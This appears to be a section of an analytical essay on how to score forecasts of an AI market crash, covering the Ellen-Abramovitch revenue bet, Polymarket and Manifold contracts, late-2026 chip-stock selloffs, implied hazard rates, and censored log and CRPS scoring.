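The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists older examples. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell expected a computer to be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. The site also quotes a 1970 forecast by Marvin Minsky that a machine would match an average person's general intelligence within three to eight years, although Minsky maintained that the magazine that published it had misquoted him. As with Zitron, the scorer has to check the original wording before recording a miss. The site lists forecasts that failed or are still open but none that came true, so it can't measure the optimists' accuracy,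 just as a list of Zitron's worst calls can't measure his.

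## Bets and markets on an AI crash in 2026: scoring before the event has happened

Zitron's February 2027 date has not arrived, but several other forecasts of an AI crash have a deadline of December 31, 2026. They include a bet of $5,000 against $25,000, contracts on two prediction markets and a magazine's new-year prediction. Their rules differ so much that the bet was effectively over by February 2026, while people may still be arguing about the magazine's prediction long after December. The boom was still going in early December, so a scorer needs a way to grade forecasts of an event that hasn't happened.

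### A bet on three revenue figures

In the spring of 2025 Remmelt Ellen, who wants to restrict AI companies, offered to pay $3,125 if AI did not crash within a year, in return for $25,000 if it did. Ellen took these stakes to imply a 12.5% chance of a crash, but they break even at 11%. He had earlier guessed 40% for that year, without precise criteria. When a reader asked why he offered such poor odds, he replied that he wanted to make a profit. He was also unsure how to define a crash, and considered using a 40% slump in venture capital for AI start-ups, a 30% slump in chatbot subscriptions, data center companies failing to cover their debts, or a majority vote.

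Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader and forecaster, accepted a version of the bet on May 8, 2025. Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, set out the terms. Ellen pays $5,000 if there is no crash by the end of 2026, and Abramovitch pays $25,000 if there is. A crash means that at least two of these three things happen:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
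- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data center revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

The bet breaks even at a 16.7% chance of a crash. The stakes alone would show only that Ellen thought a crash was more likely than that and Abramovitch thought it was less likely, but both also stated a probability. Ellen gave himself about a 25% chance of winning, for an expected profit of $2,500. Abramovitch put Ellen's chance at about 4%, mostly from accidents such as fraud at one of the companies, which gave Abramovitch an expected profit of $3,800. Eleven days later Ellen cut his estimate to one in eight, which implied an expected loss of $1,250, but he kept to the bet.

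The thresholds were a compromise. Ellen expected a crash by 2029 but thought it would most plausibly come on the investment side, with customers still paying for their subscriptions, so he first suggested measures of investment. Abramovitch did not want the bet to depend on interest rates, tariffs or one huge funding round at a company like SpaceX. They also discussed using a fall in Anthropic's valuation, but Ellen worried that its executives would refuse to sell shares at a lower price unless forced to, like homeowners in a downturn. When a reader pointed out that the agreed criteria required revenue to fall by at least half, Ellen conceded that they captured his view only indirectly. He had also asked for high odds and had to make concessions to get them.

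### How revenue growth ended the bet early

OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025 and Anthropic more than $1 billion, both well above their thresholds for that year, so Abramovitch could lose only if there was a collapse in 2026. When Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* appeared at the new year, OpenAI's annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) had recently passed $20 billion, and Anthropic's was about $9 billion. At those rates, Anthropic would take 16 days to earn $400 million and OpenAI would take 29 days to earn $1.6 billion. By early February, two of the three conditions could no longer be met, so the bet was over almost eleven months before its deadline. Abramovitch asked for payment and offered to make a similar bet again.

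No later event could change this result, so a scorer can record it at once, unlike the predictions Brooks closed early while they could still fail. The Brier scores are 0.063 for Ellen's 25%, 0.016 for his revised 12.5% and 0.002 for Abramovitch's 4%.

By late 2026 the thresholds were very far from being met. *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026) gives OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of November, and *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives Nvidia's results for its latest quarter. Anthropic's figure is the annualized rate for September.

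| Measure | Threshold in the bet | Latest level | Fall needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's yearly revenue | $1.6 billion | About $50 billion | 97% |
| Anthropic's yearly revenue | $400 million | About $65 billion | 99% |
| Nvidia's quarterly data center revenue | $8.5 billion | $107.6 billion | 92% |

A threshold in fixed dollars becomes harder to reach every month that a company grows. In 2026 the AI industry could have lost most of its investors and half its customers without Ellen winning the bet. By then he could win only if AI companies almost ceased to exist, which he had never forecast.

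His early ideas would have given a different answer, though not a better one. If the bet had been on a 40% fall in venture capital for all start-ups, the 49% fall in KPMG's total during 2026 would have counted as a crash. But the fall was only 19% without OpenAI's first-quarter round, so Abramovitch had been right to worry about one round dominating the figures.

### Four more forecasts for the same deadline

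Contracts on Polymarket pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 10 cents corresponds to a probability of roughly 10%. Its "AI bubble burst" contract pays out if three events from a list happen within 90 days. Henrikh (2026), in *Is AI a bubble?*, lists them:

- Nvidia's shares fall 50% below their all-time high.
- SOXX, a fund that holds chip companies' shares, falls 40% below its high.
- OpenAI or Anthropic declares bankruptcy.
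- Another company acquires OpenAI.
- The rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip is $1 an hour or less for five days in a row.
- TSMC, ASML, Broadcom, Arista or Supermicro, which all supply AI hardware, falls 50% below its high.

Henrikh counts seven events, probably because the two bankruptcies are separate entries in the contract.

Manifold, where people trade with play money, has at least two questions on the subject. One of them, *AI bubble pops in 2026?*, resolves "yes" if the "Magnificent Seven" (Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Apple and Tesla) suffer a "sustained" fall of at least 20% from their peak in a three-month period. It also resolves "yes" if the Nasdaq-100 falls 15% in three months and major financial media explicitly blame the bursting of an AI bubble or something similar. The price was 25% in March 2026.

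The other, Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop by X date?*, offers a series of deadlines and a single test. A fund that holds the same seven companies must close at least 35% below one of its closes in the previous ten trading days. The market's creator first proposed a smaller fall, then raised the threshold to 35% after others objected that 20% was too little. One critic still thought ten days was too short, because the Nasdaq declined over a long period after 2000, and proposed a fall of 40% from any peak with less than half of the loss recovered within a year. The creator replied that a popping bubble is by definition quick. The critic's version is closer to what most people fear, but nobody could confirm a "yes" until a year after the fall.

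Transformer, a publication about AI, published the least precise forecast of the four. Its managing editor, Jasper Jackson, predicted that the bubble "will deflate — or actually pop" and called a crash "highly likely", if not guaranteed. He cited reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $830 billion, about 40 times its annualized revenue. He gave no threshold or number, and no deadline apart from the one in the article's title. In the same article, the editor, Shakeel Hashim, made a conflicting prediction that Anthropic's and OpenAI's valuations would "continue to soar". A scorer should grade the two writers separately, because otherwise the publication could take credit for whichever forecast comes true.

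### The AI market in the autumn of 2026

CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq fell 147 points on September 14, after leaders of AI companies called for slower development. The market fell much further on November 5, two days after the American midterm elections. Oreskovic's *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (2026) says that voters had overwhelmingly backed candidates and ballot measures that would curb data centers, and that investors feared the AI boom would stop early or slow down. Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) puts the S&P 500's loss at 4.4%.

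Forecasts of investment changed too. Oreskovic quotes Dan Ives, a usually optimistic technology analyst, who now expected growth in the industry's capital spending to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029. Ives still expected the largest companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports an estimate by the bank UBS that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the data center capacity America was expected to add in 2028. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt rose to a record, which is much closer to what Ellen feared than anything in his bet.

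The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 chip companies, lost 12% on November 5, almost 11% on November 20 and almost 8% on November 24. At its close on November 20 it was 43% below its June 22 record. By December 4, despite losing 6.4% that day, it had recovered to 36% below the record and was still 32% higher than at the start of the year.

Ehsan links the fall on December 4 to a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue had been flat for two months and was almost 20% below the company's target. But Anthropic's shares rose more than 4% to a new high that day, according to 每日经济新闻's *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售* (2026). Two weeks earlier they had fallen 12% in a day. That week, Landymore (2026) reports in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*, the economist Gary Gensler, a former head of the American markets regulator, called AI "already a bubble". He said he couldn't tell exactly when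 the storm would come or how bad it would be, so his forecast can't be scored.

### The same facts under five sets of rules

Each set of rules leads to its own verdict on that autumn:

| Forecast | What would make it come true | Position on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ellen's side of the bet | Two of three revenue figures below fixed thresholds | Impossible since early February |
| Polymarket | Three listed events within 90 days | One probably met, one narrowly missed |
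| Manifold, 2026 question | Seven companies down 20%, or the Nasdaq-100 down 15% and an AI bubble blamed | Open to argument |
| Manifold, dated question | The same seven down 35% within ten trading days | Almost certainly not met |
| Transformer | The bubble deflates or pops | Depends on the judge |

Polymarket's condition for the chip fund SOXX was probably met in November, when the index was 43% below its record. But the fund holds 34 positions in different proportions from the index, so a judge would need the fund's own prices. Nvidia's shares came close to meeting their condition, a 50% fall from the all-time high, in November but did not. The stock-market report *Nvidia-Aktie mit -32%* (2026) gives that high as $243.37, so the price would have to fall to about $122. The shares closed at $150.57 on December 3, according to 第一财经's *道指终结七连阳* (2026). After falling almost 8% the next day,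 they were about 43% below the high, and a further fall of 12% would meet the condition.

Henrikh describes the contract as requiring "three simultaneous catastrophes" and thinks 10% may even be too high a price for it, without accounting for how closely three of the events are linked. Nvidia, the chip fund and the hardware suppliers tend to fall together, and the fund, SOXX, holds Nvidia. If each of the three events had a 20% chance, the chance of all three would be less than 1% if they were independent and 20% if they always happened together. One severe selloff in chip shares could produce a "yes" without any AI company going bankrupt.

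Manifold's 2026 question leaves much more to the judge. The rules don't say whether the seven companies count together or one by one, which matters because Nvidia alone has fallen far more than 20%. They also don't say how long a fall must last to be "sustained". The listed sources cover the S&P 500, the Nasdaq-100 and the news, but none provides a total for the seven. The second route also requires a judgment about language. Reuters, one of the named outlets, attributed the November 5 selloff to worry that the election would slow the building of data centers and to doubts about the returns on AI spending. That is a fall caused by AI, but people could reasonably disagree about whether it is an "AI bubble burst or similar characterization".

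Jackson's prediction is right if "deflate" covers a 43% fall in chip shares from their June record, and wrong if it requires AI shares to end the year below where they began. "Highly likely" has no fixed meaning, but a reader might put it at 85%, between Sherman Kent's "probable" and "almost certain". That would give Jackson a Brier score of 0.02 on the first reading and 0.72 on the second. So far, his prediction fails the price-level test used on the dot-com warnings. When the index closed 43% below its record in November, anyone who had sold chip shares at New Year on his advice would still have had to pay 19% more to buy them back.

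### Reading a hazard rate from prices

A market with two deadlines gives more than two probabilities, because the difference between them contains a hazard rate. On September 23, 2026, according to Henrikh, the Polymarket contract stood at 10% for December 31 and 21% for June 30, 2027. The second figure includes the first. The 11 points between them are the chance of a burst in the first half of 2027, and the boom gets that far only 90% of the time:

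Hazard rate for the half-year = (0.21 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 12%

That is a hazard rate of about 23% a year. The 10% for the remaining 14 weeks of 2026 is equivalent to about 32% a year. The price for the later deadline was only about twice as high, although that deadline was almost three times as far away. The prices therefore implied that a burst was more likely per week before New Year than after it. Henrikh, however, takes the higher price for the later date to mean that the crowd's view is "not yet".

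Manifold's dated question has enough deadlines for a whole survival curve. The table uses its prices from May 2026.

| Deadline | Price | Chance of a burst in the quarter, if none before |
|---|---|---|
| June 30, 2026 | 4% | 4% |
| September 30, 2026 | 10% | 6% |
| December 31, 2026 | 20% | 11% |
| March 31, 2027 | 22% | 3% |
| June 30, 2027 | 27% | 6% |
| September 30, 2027 | 34% | 10% |
| December 31, 2027 | 41% | 11% |
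| March 31, 2028 | 43% | 3% |

The hazard rate climbs toward the end of each year and then drops to 3%. There is no obvious reason for AI shares to be four times as likely to collapse in the autumn as in the following winter. People probably pay more attention to year-end deadlines, and nobody has corrected the odds for the other deadlines.

Converted to a yearly rate, the March price of Manifold's 2026 question, the May price for December on its dated question and Polymarket's September price all come to roughly 30%. This agreement is also suspicious, because the events are very different. A 35% fall in ten trading days is far rarer than a 20% fall in three months, and even the chip index, which usually swings more than the seven giants, lost only 17% in the week to November 20. Many traders may have bet on the title, "will the AI bubble pop", without reading the rules.

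### Thin trading and disputed results

A price from a small market can reflect the views of very few people. Manifold's 2026 question had 59 traders by March and a total volume of about 7,500 units of play money. One trader had placed an order to spend 15,000 units, twice everything traded until then, on "yes" at 15%. While that order stood, sceptics would have had to stake about 85,000 units against it to push the price below 15%, whatever most traders believed.

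Polymarket uses real money, and its contract had traded about $3 million. Henrikh treats this as the amount people had spent to produce the forecast, but trading volume counts a dollar again each time it changes hands, so much less may have been at risk on any one day. Long waits also distort prices. Someone who thinks the June 2027 price of 21% is too high can buy "no" for 79 cents, but the money is then tied up for nine months. With government bonds paying almost 5% a year, the trade is worthwhile only if the true chance is below about 18%, assuming the market pays no interest on the stake. Applying the same correction to the December price reduces the hazard rate for early 2027 from 12% to about 10%.

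A scorer should copy the price from the market's own page and record the date. The week Henrikh found a price of 10% there, other websites quoted the contract at 14%, 16%, 24% and 34%. If the bubble doesn't burst by New Year, a 10% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01 and a 34% forecast gets 0.12. The September prices predate the November selloff, so they can't be used as the market's estimate in December.

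The rules matter again when the market settles. On Polymarket, owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on disputed results, and the losing side forfeits part of its holdings to the winners. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains that each voter therefore tries to guess what the others will choose, which is usually the truth. This failed at least once, in 2025, when holders of "yes" pushed through a ruling that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States. A Polymarket employee objected two minutes before voting closed, saw that it was too late and changed sides. In another case, the rules named a map as the source. Somebody altered it for a few hours, and a contract on the capture of a Ukrainian town paid out although Russia had not captured it.

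Most disputes come from honest ambiguity, such as whether the jacket Ukraine's president wore was a suit. The AI contract has similar ambiguities. If another company bought a large minority stake in OpenAI with special voting rights, voters would have to decide whether that was an acquisition. The requirement that the chip rental price stay low for five days in a row sensibly protects against a single false figure.

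### Scoring a boom that has not ended

Each of these questions should resolve "yes" or "no" on January 1, 2027, but the larger question of how long the boom will last will probably still be open. Such a case is right-censored, and leaving it out until the boom ends biases the scores. In the simulation by Taggart and colleagues, only 21% of the products had failed after four months. When only those products were scored, the forecaster who always expected failures too early scored 0.24 and the correct one scored 0.32 (lower is better), because the early forecaster's mistakes about the other 79% were not counted.

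The solution is to fix a horizon in advance and score every forecast on what happened up to that date. Let F(s) be the forecast probability that the boom has ended by date s, f(t) the forecast density at date t (the chance per year that the boom ends at that moment) and τ the horizon. The censored log score is

Score = −ln f(t) if the boom ends at t, before the horizon

Score = −ln(1 − F(τ)) if it is still going at the horizon

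If the boom is still going at the horizon τ, the score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave that it would last that long. Forecasts for later dates don't affect the score, so nobody can gain by misstating them, and the score is proper. For a forecaster who states the same hazard rate h every year, let λ = −ln(1 − h). The score is λt − ln λ if the boom ends after t years, before the horizon, and λτ if it is still going at the horizon.

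Three hypothetical forecasters start in May 2025, when Ellen and Abramovitch made their bet. They put the yearly chance of a crash at 40%, 10% and 1%. The 40% was Ellen's first guess for 2025. The first column of scores covers the 19 months to December 2026.

| Yearly chance of a crash | No crash by December 2026 | Crash after two years | Crash after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.81 | 1.69 | 5.78 |
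| 10% | 0.17 | 2.46 | 3.30 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 4.62 | 4.70 |

Only scores in the same column can be compared. The 1% forecaster leads slightly so far, because the boom had a 98% chance of lasting this long on the 1% forecast and 45% on the 40% forecast, a ratio of only 2.2. A crash in May 2027 would put the 40% forecaster far ahead. The best-scoring λ is 1/t, which means a 39% annual chance of a crash if the crash comes after two years and 9.5% if it comes after ten. The 40% forecaster beats the 10% forecaster if the crash comes within about 3.9 years, by early 2029, and beats the 1% forecaster if it comes within about 7.8 years. Ellen's expectation of a crash by 2029 would therefore score well even though he lost his bet.

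The other score that Taggart and colleagues recommend is a version of the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It applies the Brier score at every date up to the horizon and adds up the results. Let o(s) be 1 if the boom has ended by date s and 0 if it has not:

Threshold-weighted CRPS = integral from 0 to τ of (o(s) − F(s))² ds

The CRPS is measured in time, and lower is better. If there is no crash by December 2026, the three forecasters score 72 days, 5 days and about an hour. Over a ten-year horizon, a crash after two years gives them 0.5, 2.6 and 7.1 years, which ranks them in the same order as the log score. If the boom lasts the full ten years, they score 7.1, 1.8 and 0.03 years. The 1% forecaster then comes first, whereas the log score for a crash at the ten-year mark puts the 10% forecaster first. The CRPS with this horizon gives no credit for expecting the boom to end soon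 after ten years rather than never.

The horizon can also change which of two imperfect forecasters scores better. In the simulation, one forecaster had good information but always expected failures too late, and another had less information but used it correctly. The first scored better with a horizon of six months and slightly worse with twelve. A scorer who waits for a crash before choosing the horizon could pick the winner, so both sides should agree on it beforehand.

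Some forecasts can't be scored fairly before the boom ends. Taggart and colleagues prove that this is true of an average, such as "I expect the boom to last another six years on average", because it depends on how long the longest booms last, which the scorer has not yet seen. A median, such as "There is an even chance that it will be over by 2030", can be scored at any horizon, although a check before 2030 can count against it only if the boom ends early.

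### Testing calibration on one boom

One boom can end only once, so it seems to provide a single forecast to check. A forecaster who states a hazard rate every year provides more. Each January they give the chance h that the boom will end that year, given that it has lasted so far, and each December the outcome o is 1 or 0. A well-calibrated forecaster can't know in which direction they will be wrong next year, whatever has happened before. Their yearly errors therefore average out, and a scorer can pool them:

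Total error = sum of (o − h)

Typical size of the total error by luck = square root of the sum of h(1 − h)

If no crash happens, the test is whether the boom has lasted longer than forecast. The table shows how slowly evidence builds against each of the three forecasters while the boom continues.

| Yearly chance of a crash | Chance of five quiet years | Quiet years needed before the chance falls below 5% |
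|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8% | 6 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

A boom that lasts six years can discredit a forecaster who gave it a 40% chance of ending each year. A forecaster who gave it a 1% chance each year can be discredited only if it ends. If it ended within two years, that forecaster would have given the event a 2% chance. Evidence against people who predict a crash therefore builds up gradually, while a single crash can discredit people who deny one. Forecasting every quarter instead of every year doesn't speed this up, because a 12% chance of ending each quarter gives the boom the same 8% chance of lasting five years as a 40% chance each year.

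Pooling several booms is more useful than scoring one. Suppose a forecaster who always says 10% a year has covered ten booms for four years each. If that rate is right, about four booms should have ended, though anywhere from one to seven would be within ordinary luck. If the true rate were 20%, about eight should have ended. But booms in different industries often end together, as the ETH Zurich group's 25 windows showed, so these 40 boom-years can contain less evidence than 40 independent ones would.

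Forecasts with overlapping horizons contain even less information. Suppose that on the first of every month from May to December 2025, a forecaster said there would be no crash within a year. If no crash had happened by December 2026, all eight forecasts would have come true. But together they cover only 19 months, so they provide less evidence than two separate yearly forecasts. If the forecaster continued every month and a crash came in June 2027, that single event would make the twelve most recent forecasts fail.

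The deadlines on Manifold's dated question overlap in the same way. From May to December 2026 its prices were 4%, 10% and 20% for three successive deadlines. If all three pass without a crash, adding up their log scores gives 0.37, which counts the period before June 30 three times and the summer twice. Scoring the three quarterly hazard rates instead gives

−ln 0.96 − ln 0.9375 − ln 0.889 = −ln 0.80 = 0.22

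which is exactly the censored log score for a boom that was still going at the end of the year.
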